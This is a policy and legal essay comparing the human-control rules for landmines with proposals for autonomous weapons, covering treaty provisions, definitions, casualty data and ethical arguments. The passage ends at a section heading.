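# Human control over landmines and autonomous weapons: why the demands differ and where the line is drawn

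## What a person decides and what the weapon decides

A landmine is a munition that lies on, under or near the ground and explodes when a person or vehicle touches it or comes close. An autonomous weapon is one that, after a person has switched it on, identifies, selects and attacks targets with no further human intervention. The two definitions overlap considerably, because nobody decides to destroy a particular vehicle at the moment an anti-tank mine goes off. The soldier who buried the mine may by then be far away or dead. Yet many of the governments and lawyers who accept anti-tank mines are reluctant to let a flying weapon with much better sensors select and attack targets without human intervention.

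The puzzle concerns anti-vehicle mines. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, the kind that people set off by stepping on them, but most anti-vehicle mines remain lawful, and usually no one watches over them.

One way to avoid comparing mines with autonomous weapons is to deny that a mine is one, as the United States roughly did in May 2025 at UN talks on "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS). Varella's *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (2025) records the American argument that contact mines have historically been unable to identify a target and simply explode on contact, and that states should leave them out of the discussion because specific rules already cover them. South Korea made similar remarks. Sauer's *An Ethical Mine Field* (2024) argues that a tripwire anti-personnel mine is either on or off and selects nothing, while an anti-tank mine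 whose sensor can tell a tank from a car has crude autonomy. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, counts both kinds. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons because a sensor reading, not a person, triggers them.

Whether a mine counts as an autonomous weapon depends on which official definition is used. According to Enemark's *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to the British parliament, the US government has since 2012 called a weapon autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" after activation without an operator. The British government's stricter definition required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no mine does, and probably no weapon now in service does either.

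The American point about identification is fair, but it makes the difference in demands harder to explain. A pressure fuse's inability to tell a tank from a loaded bus is an odd reason to supervise it less than a weapon that can tell them apart.

### The steps of an attack

In an attack, somebody chooses the type of target and sets the place and time, and somebody activates the weapon. A person or a machine then identifies an object as the right type, selects it for attack and engages it, which means applying force. The last step is stopping, either by calling off a strike or by switching the weapon off.

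A machine identifies a target by comparing sensor readings with a target profile, the set of readings (weight, heat, shape, radar signal) that it treats as a target. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that some delegations in the UN talks took "identify" to mean drawing up the profile, while others took it to mean recognising an object that fits. People normally draw up the profile, even for the most independent weapons, so a definition based on the first meaning would exclude nearly every weapon. From here on, "identify" means recognising an object that fits the profile.

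Choosing a type of target also differs from choosing a specific target. The chair of the talks recorded this as the group's understanding, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026. If the people planning an attack pick out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the targets themselves, but if they name only a class of objects and the system selects which ones to strike, the weapon is still autonomous.

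The table sets out who does what for four weapons.

| Step | Pressure-fused anti-vehicle mine | Sensor-fused top-attack mine | Radar-hunting loitering munition | Remotely piloted drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target type | People, as a weight threshold | People, as vehicle signatures | People, as radar signals | People |
| Setting place and time | People fix the spot; the time stays open | People fix the spot and so the zone around it; the time stays open | People choose a search area; flight time caps the duration | People, for each strike |
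| Activating | Soldier arms it | Soldier arms it | Crew launches it | Crew launches it, but it cannot yet strike |
| Identifying | Fuse, if a load counts as identification | Weapon | Weapon | Crew, from the video feed |
| Selecting | Fuse: whatever presses hard enough | Weapon | Weapon | Crew |
| Engaging | Weapon | Weapon | Weapon | Crew gives the order to fire |
| Stopping | Nobody, short of clearing the mine or a built-in timer | A timer, or a remote switch if it has one | Nobody, in fire-and-forget use | Crew, until late in the attack |

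The pressure mine has the simplest target profile. Anti-vehicle mines often need more weight to set them off than anti-personnel mines do, as the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor explains, but the fuse responds only to that weight, so a heavy tractor can set off a mine meant for a tank. Sauer describes a mine with a slightly more detailed profile, the German PARM, a Cold War weapon that sits beside a road and fires an anti-tank warhead sideways when a vehicle crosses a thin fibre-optic cable. The sensor measures how much light gets through the cable. A car can cross it safely, but a tank squeezes it enough to set off the mine. Sauer points out that a heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in its tyre might do the same.

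Top-attack mines, such as the American M93 Hornet and the Russian PTKM-1R, endanger vehicles anywhere within a circle around them, not only those that drive over them. Sensors detect the sound and ground vibration of an approaching vehicle. The mine then launches a small munition into the air, which scans for the vehicle and fires down through its roof.

A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. The best-known radar hunter is the Israeli Harpy. IAI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), the manufacturer's brochure, advertises a "fully autonomous" weapon that searches for, identifies and attacks enemy radars, and IAI's website adds that crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. As with a mine, the victim triggers the attack, here by switching on a radar rather than driving over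 a fuse. However, Bode and Watts (2023) note in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that it remains unclear whether armed forces have ever fielded weapons like the Harpy in an autonomous mode.

The crew of a piloted drone takes every step that matters. The aircraft may steer itself and stay locked on to a target the pilot has picked, but neither function makes it an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. The boundary is less clear in practice. According to Bode and Watts, most loitering munitions come with the promise that an operator authorises each strike, watches through a datalink and can call off the attack. In many of these, though, the software identifies the target and proposes it to the operator, who still approves the attack.

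In the first three columns, the weapon identifies, selects and engages the target. The columns differ in what people have fixed beforehand. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British advocacy group Article 36, contrasts systems that apply force to a "what" with those for which a commander has stipulated "where and when". A pressure mine has features of both. Its user knows to the metre where any explosion will happen, but has very little control over what will cause it and almost none over when. The user of a Harpy has more control over what it strikes and an outer limit on when, but knows much less about where.

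### Four levels of human involvement

Human involvement in a weapon's use comes at four levels. The least demanding is activation alone: a person arms or launches the weapon, which can then strike without another human decision. At the next level, people set limits before activation on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. Under active oversight, a person watches the weapon while it operates and can stop it in time. Under approval of each strike, the weapon cannot fire until a person authorises that particular attack.

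A force can combine these forms of control, so they don't form a strict ranking. A ship's crew may confine a defensive gun to a sector of sky and also supervise it, ready to intervene. Mines can also involve more control than activation alone. The PARM deactivates itself after a set period, which limits its duration. Any buried mine stays where the soldier put it, which in a sense limits its area, though this is more because the mine can't move than because anyone judged the risk. The classic pressure mine remains at activation alone mainly because it has no end date and can outlast the war.

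The lowest level is also rarer than the debate might suggest. The ICRC reports that people currently supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and that most of these weapons are used only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. The exception it names is mines, which forces have used with far fewer restrictions and with "unacceptable humanitarian consequences". The way mines have been used is therefore poor evidence that anyone thought it wise to have so few restrictions.

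Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* divides the scale differently, into five levels. At the first, a commander deliberates with full awareness of the target area. At the second, the commander chooses from targets that a computer suggests. At the third, the commander merely approves the computer's choice, and at the fourth has only a short time to veto it. At the fifth, the commander has no part in selecting or attacking the target. Sharkey would accept the first level, and the second if there is enough time to deliberate. His scale separates careful approval from rubber-stamping, while "approval of each strike" covers both. But it puts a forgotten minefield and a tightly bounded radar-hunting weapon together at level five, and states have mostly been arguing about the difference between those two.

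The common shorthand has the same weakness, because it describes only the moment of the strike. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon needs approval for each strike, "on the loop" if the person supervises and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if neither holds. Suppose one crew launches a radar-hunting weapon over open sea for forty minutes, after checking that no civilian ships are near and that only enemy warships emit the signals in its target profile. Another crew launches the same weapon over a port city with a profile nobody has checked. Both crews are out of the loop, but the first has already settled most of what can happen.

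The labels also describe weapons when they should describe how weapons are used. IAI sells the Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy, with a choice of "man in the loop" or fully autonomous operation, so the same aircraft can fall at either end of the scale depending on how it is operated. Having a person in the loop guarantees little control by itself. Bode and Watts warn that sensor-based targeting can leave human control over particular strikes "more nominal than meaningful".

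### The law and the forum

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, has three rules that apply to every attack. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan or carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

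All three require a person's judgement, and with an autonomous weapon the person has to make that judgement earlier. The ICRC holds, though not everyone agrees, that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation. On that view, the commander must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as it stays active. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren by the afternoon, and whoever activates the weapon must allow for that beforehand.

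States have discussed these problems mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties usually decide by consensus. Its protocols cover particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is also open to non-parties, international organisations and campaign groups. The group cannot make law. From 2024, its task was to formulate elements of a possible instrument by consensus, and it worked from successive drafts by its chair, known as the rolling text. It adopted a final report on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years, according to the chair in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference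 of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory session.

Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) observe in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* that states accept that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to autonomous weapons but differ over how it applies and whether it needs additions. Many delegations favour a two-tier approach, which would ban the systems that cannot comply with IHL and regulate the rest.

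### Three meanings of "stricter"

People who say that autonomous weapons face stricter demands than mines may mean that the rules require more human involvement, ban more weapons or uses outright, or impose heavier technical duties such as testing, reliability and self-deactivation. Rules can be stricter in one of these ways without being stricter in the others, so arguments about mines go wrong when people switch between these meanings.

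The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) makes three demands. It defends the draft report's requirement of human judgement and control. It asks to keep the draft's prohibitions and add one on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the treaty definition of an anti-personnel mine. It also insists on technical duties, including tests in realistic and variable environments. The ICRC would also confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Although this rules out every other target, it is better understood as a limit set before activation than as a ban, because the weapon itself stays lawful and the rule governs what its user may set it to attack.

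Human involvement can determine whether a ban applies. Human Rights Watch (2018) points out that the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off but excludes those that an operator detonates. The same explosive can therefore fall inside or outside the ban, depending on who sets it off.

A weapon can become more sophisticated without changing which decisions it makes and which its user makes. Sauer imagines a new PARM with a camera, a heat sensor, a microphone and a remote off-switch. It would fire only at something that weighs, looks and sounds like a particular Russian tank. The mine would still select and engage the target itself, but Sauer argues that its user would have more control than the user of the old one, because the effects are easier to foresee and the weapon is easier to turn off. Foreseeing the effects depends on the sensors working as advertised,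 and Sauer concedes that an enemy might fool them and that a severed link would disable the off-switch.

Anti-personnel mines are already subject to a ban of a kind that states have yet to agree for autonomous weapons. Debate in the CCW over anti-vehicle mines has largely been about technical and practical duties. Article 36's *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* lists detectability, the marking and monitoring of minefields, limits on active life and the danger of over-sensitive fuses, and reports that several delegations opposed the most protective proposals. None of those measures would let a person decide when a mine explodes.

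## What the law asks of people who use landmines

Three treaties govern landmines and the weapons closest to them. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 outlaws anti-personnel mines. Amended Protocol II to the CCW, adopted in 1996, regulates all kinds of mines for states that keep them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 does not cover mines, but it exempts certain munitions that use their own sensors to find vehicles, which makes it one of the few treaties with a rule that fits a modern autonomous weapon. Whether the legal standard for mines is lower depends mostly on whether the mine targets people or vehicles.

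### A ban that turns on the trigger

Parties to the United Nations' Mine Ban Convention promise never to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer these mines, or to help anyone else do so. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years, with possible extensions, to clear the mines already in their soil. Until the land is cleared, they must mark, monitor and fence it to keep civilians out. They may keep a small number of mines to train deminers. The treaty allows no reservations, so a state cannot opt out of particular articles when it joins.

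The ban covers any mine that can injure or kill and is designed to be exploded by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", whatever its size, explosive charge or accuracy. A buried charge that a watching soldier fires by wire falls outside this definition because the soldier sets it off. The convention never mentions this method, which soldiers call command detonation, but Australia stated in a declaration printed in the United Nations treaty register that the term anti-personnel mine "does not include command detonated munitions".

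This is already a rule about human involvement. An operator who sets off a charge has approved that particular strike, which is the most demanding of the four levels of involvement. A tripwire mine stays illegal even if its user fences it, gives it a timer and posts a sentry beside it. For explosives on the ground that target people, neither limits set before activation nor active oversight is enough. Few governments or campaign groups would require as much human involvement for autonomous weapons in general.

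The convention bans mines that are set off by their victims, but it does not require a person to approve each explosion. A charge on a timer falls outside the ban because no victim sets it off, even though nobody makes a decision at the moment it explodes. An operator who fires at a noise in the dark also complies with the convention, though perhaps not with the rule of distinction. The preamble bases the ban on the fact that mines kill and maim civilians, especially children, for years after soldiers lay them, and it does not discuss what machines should be allowed to decide.

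The ban also covers only munitions that explode on, under or near the ground. A sentry gun that fires at anyone who walks into view has the same kind of trigger as a tripwire mine, but the convention does not cover it because it is a gun. The ICRC's proposal to reuse the convention's wording for autonomous weapons would cover such guns.

### Rules for states that keep mines

States outside the ban may still have duties under the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), known as Amended Protocol II. It took effect in December 1998 and has 107 parties, according to the United Nations.

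Some legal duties apply to every mine. A party to a conflict is responsible for all the mines it uses, and must clear them or keep them safely fenced off once active hostilities end. It must take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, considering the minefield's long-term effects on them and whether an alternative would work. It must also warn civilians beforehand, unless circumstances do not permit it.

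The law also requires detailed records. Whoever lays a minefield by hand must record its position relative to at least two reference points, the number and type of mines, the fuses, the date and time of laying, and the mines' lifetime. Where feasible, the record must show the exact location of every mine. For mines delivered by artillery, rocket or aircraft, the record need only give an estimate of the area, the number of mines and the time after which they destroy themselves. When the fighting stops, each side must share its records of minefields on land it no longer controls, although it may withhold them while enemy troops remain on its territory.

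The law sets extra rules for anti-personnel mines. An ordinary mine detector must be able to find them, so each must give a signal at least as strong as eight grams of iron would. A force that lays them by hand must either use mines that expire or place them inside a marked and fenced perimeter, which military personnel monitor to keep civilians out. If it uses a perimeter, it must clear the mines before it leaves or hand the area to another state's forces that accept the same duties.

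Two features make a mine expire. A self-destruction mechanism blows it up after a set time. If that fails, self-deactivation disables the mine when an essential component, typically a battery, runs out. Under the protocol's Technical Annex, no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and with both features combined, no more than one in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days. These are standards for design and construction, so a mine that meets them may perform worse in conditions such as frozen mud.

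Anti-personnel mines delivered by artillery or from the air must always meet these figures, presumably because the side using them cannot fence off land the enemy holds. States with old stocks could postpone compliance for up to nine years after the protocol entered into force, a period that ended in December 2007.

Soldiers may leave a mine unattended if it will soon stop working. Otherwise, they have to fence off the area and guard it. The guards are there to control who can reach the mine. They don't exercise active oversight in the sense used here, since they cannot stop a mine from exploding under someone who gets past them. But because a mine cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, controlling access may protect civilians better than an off-switch would. The rule is weakest when the front moves, which is when minefields are most likely to lose their guards. Forces that lose the area to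 enemy action no longer have to guard or clear it, and the side that captures it has to maintain the protections only "to the maximum extent feasible".

A special rule covers weapons that throw their fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees, such as the American Claymore. A force may use such a weapon without a fence for up to 72 hours, even if a tripwire can set it off, but only if the weapon is right beside the unit that placed it and military personnel monitor the area and keep civilians out.

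### What is left for anti-vehicle mines

Anti-vehicle mines are exempt from nearly all of these rules. The requirements on detectability, fencing and expiry within a fixed number of days apply only to anti-personnel mines. A force can lawfully bury a plastic anti-tank mine that ordinary detectors can't find, without a fence or an expiry date, if it records the mine, takes all feasible precautions and deals with the mine after the fighting. How much a commander has to do depends largely on how "feasible" is interpreted.

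For anti-vehicle mines delivered by artillery or from the air, the protocol requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation with a back-up, but again only "to the extent feasible". It sets no maximum failure rate and no number of days after which the mine must stop working. The mine has to stop working once it "no longer serves the military purpose" for which its user placed it, so the user decides when that is.

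A few technical bans apply to all mines. Nobody may use a mine that explodes in response to the magnetic field of a common mine detector. Some mines have an anti-handling device, which explodes the mine when someone tampers with it. If such a mine deactivates itself, the device must stop working no later than the mine does.

Anti-handling devices also created a problem for the Mine Ban Convention, because they make an anti-vehicle mine explode in response to a person. Under the convention, an anti-vehicle mine does not count as an anti-personnel mine just because it has such a device. The convention defines the device narrowly, as something that reacts when a person tampers with the mine or otherwise "intentionally" disturbs it. On a plain reading, a fuse so sensitive that a passer-by could set it off by stumbling would not qualify for the exclusion, though it may be hard to prove what a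 fuse was designed to do.

Laying mines may soon require less human work as well. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson 2026) reports that the army is testing an autonomous version of the Volcano, a dispenser that can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres (about 13 hectares). Amended Protocol II makes a state responsible for every mine it uses, whether a soldier or a machine lays it, but does not require a person to be present. The protocol does not count mines as remotely delivered if a land-based system throws them less than 500 metres and its other rules are met. Anti-vehicle mines laid this way are therefore exempt from the requirement that remotely delivered ones expire where feasible.

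### An exemption for munitions that search

The United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. The objection to them was that they hit a wide area indiscriminately and leave unexploded submunitions behind, which can kill people for years, much as mines do. States exempted one group of weapons that was meant to avoid both problems. To qualify, a munition must meet five conditions:

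- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The German SMArt 155 artillery shell is the sort of weapon the negotiators had in mind. It releases two submunitions above the target area, and each one scans the ground as it descends and fires down at a vehicle if it detects one. Top-attack mines strike in much the same way, but first wait for a vehicle to approach. The gun crew chooses where and when to fire, while the sensor determines which vehicle is hit. By the definition used here, each submunition is an autonomous weapon, though it operates for only seconds.

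None of the five conditions requires anyone to confirm the target, watch the submunition or be able to call it off, which would hardly be possible in the time available. The conditions are mostly technical requirements, but two of them together limit the number of strikes before activation. A shell may carry at most nine submunitions, each built to engage one object, so it can make no more than nine strikes. More than a decade before the present talks reached the drafting stage, a group of states concerned enough about civilian harm to ban cluster munitions was prepared to let a machine select its target within limits.

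The clause has limited relevance to autonomous weapons. Its stated purpose is to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks from unexploded submunitions, and the negotiators were not trying to settle what a machine may decide. The clause exempts a weapon from one ban but does not make its use lawful, since distinction and proportionality still apply to every shell. Its conditions also include little on target selection, where an autonomous weapon most needs a rule. They set no accuracy standard for the sensor and do not require the "single target object" to be military, so a submunition that reliably picked out one school bus would satisfy the wording.

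The convention does not apply to mines. A state that belongs to it cannot keep a shell that scatters several small sensor-fused submunitions unless each has electronic self-destruction, even though the submunitions search for targets for only seconds. The same state may bury a sensor-fused anti-vehicle mine that could remain active for years without such a mechanism, because Amended Protocol II requires none when soldiers lay the mine by hand.

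### Casualties and departures

Landmine Monitor, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' annual survey, recorded 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, according to *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. That is about 10% more than the 6,279 reported for 2024 in the campaign's *Civilian Landmine Casualties Escalate* (2025). Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) gives at least 1,955 dead and 4,930 injured. About 84% of the casualties were civilians.

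Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the total, the highest since 2020, partly to new use, production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines. The figures also include casualties from other unexploded ordnance, so they cannot show how large that part is. In Myanmar, which had the most casualties (1,891), the army and its opponents are both laying mines in a continuing war. Syria had the second most, and its total rose by more than half to 1,602 after the Assad government fell and people began to return home. Many of the weapons that hurt them had remained dangerous after the fighting they were meant for, which a limit on duration is supposed to prevent.

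Five states have left the Mine Ban Convention. According to the United Nations register, their withdrawals were to take effect on 27 December 2025 for Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. In its notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), Estonia cites the "deteriorated security situation". The five states are no longer bound by the ban, but they remain parties to Amended Protocol II and must still follow its rules on fences and expiry.

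The convention has 162 parties, according to the Associated Press. The register still listed 166, but subtracting the five departures and adding Lebanon, which joined recently, also gives 162. Most of the world's states are still parties, but Russia and the United States are not.

Instead of withdrawing from the convention, Ukraine declared that it was suspending it from 17 July 2025, in a notice that appears in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025). Withdrawal would have had no immediate effect, because a state that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the conflict ends. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) describes the suspension as an attempt at reciprocity with Russia, which uses these mines and never accepted the ban, but finds it problematic under the law of treaties. Norwegian People's Aid's *States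 Parties Affirm* reports that the other parties, at their meeting in December 2025, affirmed that the convention does not allow suspension and that Ukraine remains bound by it. Landmine Monitor has found that Ukraine nevertheless uses anti-personnel mines.

The United States has loosened its policy on anti-personnel mines. Under President Biden it had prohibited their use everywhere except the Korean Peninsula. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed this in a memo of 2 December 2025 and called for a new policy, without geographic limits, to be recommended within 90 days, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. In the memo, the Department of War describes mines as a "force multiplier" that can delay or stop an enemy "with reduced manpower requirements". Critics are troubled by how few people mines need, the same feature that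 makes them attractive to the military.

FCNL, a Quaker lobby group in Washington, wrote that the United States now has no ban on using anti-personnel mines and that the memo returned policy to the first Trump administration's position. That policy, which the Department of Defense issued in 2020, recognised the country's obligations under Amended Protocol II. Those obligations do not depend on the president's policy, so American anti-personnel mines must still either expire on the protocol's timetable or lie inside a guarded perimeter.

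### Where the premise holds

The table compares the rules according to the three meanings of "stricter".

| Weapon and applicable treaty | Human involvement | Outright bans | Technical duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine, Mine Ban Convention | Victim may not be the trigger; command detonation stays lawful | Total | None for use, since no use is lawful |
| Anti-personnel mine, Amended Protocol II only | Guards at a fence, unless the mines expire | Undetectable mines; mines that neither expire nor lie in a guarded area | Detectability; limits at 30 and 120 days |
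| Anti-vehicle mine, laid by hand | Activation, with records and feasible precautions | Very few | Very few |
| Anti-vehicle mine, delivered remotely | Activation, with records and feasible precautions | Mines that do not expire, where expiry is feasible | Expiry, without figures |
| Exempt sensor-fused munition | Activation | None, if it meets all five conditions | Size, number, single target and expiry |

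In the 162 states that have accepted the ban on anti-personnel mines, the law is stricter on human involvement than most proposals for autonomous weapons, and it bans the whole category. The law is less strict in some respects for states with only Amended Protocol II, which may use the mines with nobody watching if they meet numerical technical requirements.

The claim that landmines face weaker demands for human control than autonomous weapons holds best for anti-vehicle mines laid by hand. Their users need not watch them or set an end date, and almost any design is allowed. However, this compares law already in force for mines with what people demand for autonomous weapons. No treaty in force has special rules for a radar-hunting loitering munition. Its crew and a soldier who buries an anti-tank mine must both obey the general law of armed conflict, but the soldier must also record where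 the mine is.

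## Why weapons that search for targets face stricter demands

Some arguments for strict rules on weapons that search for targets would, if sound, count against mines as well. They may justify strict rules for both weapons, but they can't explain why the rules should differ. That explanation has to rest on timing or on something that a searching weapon does and a mine does not.

In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) writes that people who think of autonomous weapons as merely "sophisticated landmines" may struggle to see why they are controversial. The comparison has limits. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2018) argues that every familiar analogy for these weapons falls short, including those to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war. Still, asking whether an argument against autonomous weapons would also work against a mine is a quick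 way to find out what the argument proves.

### Arguments that apply to mines too

The ICRC's main legal concern is that people who activate an autonomous weapon do not choose its specific target and probably won't know exactly when or where it will strike. This makes proportionality hard to judge, because they must weigh civilian harm against the advantage of destroying a target nobody has yet chosen. The ICRC accepts that a commander may weigh related strikes together, for example when several loitering munitions search for the radars of a single air-defence system, but unrelated strikes each need their own justification.

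*Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a United States working paper for the GGE, replies that commanders already use weapons in this way. An active protection system shoots down incoming rockets that nobody knew about when the crew switched it on. A commander who fears a tank attack may mine a mountain pass without a specific tank in mind. The paper argues that both uses can be lawful if the commander means to hit only military objectives, the weapon is reliable enough to do that, and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.

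The ICRC also cites mines to support its view that an attack begins when a weapon is activated, because Amended Protocol II applies several of the usual rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine. The United States holds that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack. Even if the ICRC is right, a weapon can't be unlawful just because its user doesn't know the specific target, or every anti-tank mine would be unlawful too.

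Another objection is about the people these weapons would kill. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, described "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" as a moral red line, according to Al-Monitor (2026). JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert as saying that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". In its *Box I* statement (2025), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked the GGE to reject the automation of killing.

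Sparrow tries to work out what would be wrong with it. He starts from Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war, people who deliberately harm others must relate to them as persons. If a machine decides whom to kill, nobody relates to the victim in that way. But Sparrow recognises that the machine may be only a tool, in which case the killer is the officer who launched it. That officer doesn't know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates or a soldier who lays a mine.

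Sparrow therefore makes the more modest claim that what counts as respect depends partly on convention, as with the treatment of enemy corpses. He takes public hostility to killer robots to suggest that most people think killing someone this way treats them like vermin. He admits that this argument is weaker than critics of the weapons might prefer, but he thinks it is enough to support a treaty. The argument also depends on public opinion, which could change as people get used to the weapons.

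Whatever its strength, the argument works at least as well against anti-personnel mines, which register a person only as a weight or a tug on a wire. Sparrow notes that the comparison might just make people more uncomfortable with mines. Most states have banned these mines, and the ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people too. The argument is weaker against weapons that search for tanks or radars, although those targets usually have crews. In a 2018 text excerpted by the Arms Control Association, the ICRC said ethical concerns might limit even these weapons, depending on the danger to human life.

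The law protects soldiers who have surrendered or can no longer fight, which raises a more practical problem. The ICRC warns that, to a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it. Sparrow adds that a crippled warship may have the same radar profile as a working one. A mine cannot recognise surrender either, but it stays in place, so soldiers who have given up can avoid it if they know where it is, whereas a searching weapon may find them.

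Critics also fear a "responsibility gap". If software picks targets in ways its user could not foresee, it may be unfair to blame the user and pointless to blame the software. Sparrow has defended this argument elsewhere, but he concedes it is controversial and suspects it requires a richer kind of autonomy than many of these weapons will have. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) gives the standard reply that machines are not persons in law and that responsibility stays with the people who use them and the states those people serve. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin would also hold responsible any scientists, industrialists and policymakers who break the law. American officials have also suggested that weapons could log their own operation. Those logs would give investigators much more to examine than an exploded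 mine does.

The American position doesn't close the gap entirely. It holds that mere accidents and malfunctions do not violate the law of war, even when they kill civilians, and that a commander's decision must be judged on the information available at the time. If a well-tested weapon mistakes a convoy of ambulances for military trucks, possibly nobody has broken the law. The same may be true when a lawfully laid anti-tank mine destroys a tractor, so this possibility is a poor reason for treating the two weapons differently.

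### What searching adds

Because a buried mine can't move, the unit that laid it can fence off the ground or warn the nearest village, and people who know about a minefield can avoid it. A weapon patrolling overhead can cover a hundred square kilometres of countryside, which is too large an area to fence off. The difference is smaller when rockets or aircraft scatter the mines.

The ICRC therefore concludes that if a force could feasibly use a different weapon that allows an effective warning or lets a person step in before the strike, the rule of precautions may require it to do so. The ICRC also points out that circumstances are more likely to change after activation when the area is larger and the operation longer. A force can limit both before activation, but a mine's area is small to begin with.

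Mines and autonomous weapons also differ in predictability. Just Security groups mines with toasters and old thermostats as "automatic" devices, which respond to their surroundings in a simple, mechanical way. Sparrow calls weapons "autonomous" only if they are so complex that, even when they work perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what they will attack and why. His definition excludes the Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. The ICRC is most concerned about weapons whose machine learning can change their behaviour after launch, and about swarms, whose behaviour emerges from the interaction of many units. A commander could predict only the probabilities of what such a swarm would do. The ICRC compares using a weapon that its user cannot understand or predict to firing blind, and thinks some of these systems would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

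The United States answers that states should test these weapons rigorously and have every incentive to do so, since unreliable weapons are bad for armies as well as civilians. It adds that people make the legal judgements, so the weapon only has to be capable of lawful use. This seems right but incomplete, because an error rate measured on a test range holds only for similar conditions. An enemy will try to change those conditions, for example by disguising its tanks or setting up decoys. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) makes a similar case. Scharre had helped to write the Pentagon's policy on these weapons, and Markoff's *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons* (2016) summarises his warning that they could prove uncontrollable in real environments because of design failures, hacking and deliberate deception.

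This objection applies only to some searching weapons. A missile that compares radar signals with a stored library is not much harder to understand than a fuse. And a predictable weapon isn't necessarily safe, because a pressure fuse that detonates a mine under a tank will also predictably detonate it under a loaded bus.

Another reason for stricter demands is the number of weapons that one person can release. Sparrow explains that remotely piloted aircraft send so much data by satellite that bandwidth limits how many can operate in a region at once. Autonomy removes that limit, and Arkin lists "force multiplication" among the benefits that armed forces expect. According to the ICRC, scale makes the problem of surrender worse. If a force released a swarm against soldiers and the swarm could not recognise the wounded, it might leave no survivors, which could break the rule against denying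 quarter. Gizmodo reports that Scharre has a related concern about the damage a malfunctioning weapon could do before anyone can intervene.

Mistakes accumulate differently with weapons that search for targets than with mines. After the first explosion in a minefield, people tend to stop using the road, but weapons that share the same faulty software can repeat a mistake across a whole district before anyone has understood it. Large numbers alone are not new, since one Volcano dispenser can already spread 960 mines.

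The United States argues that better weapons reduce the number needed. Its *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) cites the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. But people had chosen that bridge as the target. The example shows the value of accurate guidance, which hardly anyone disputes, but it is little evidence on whether to let a weapon choose what to hit.

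### A ban before armies depend on the weapon

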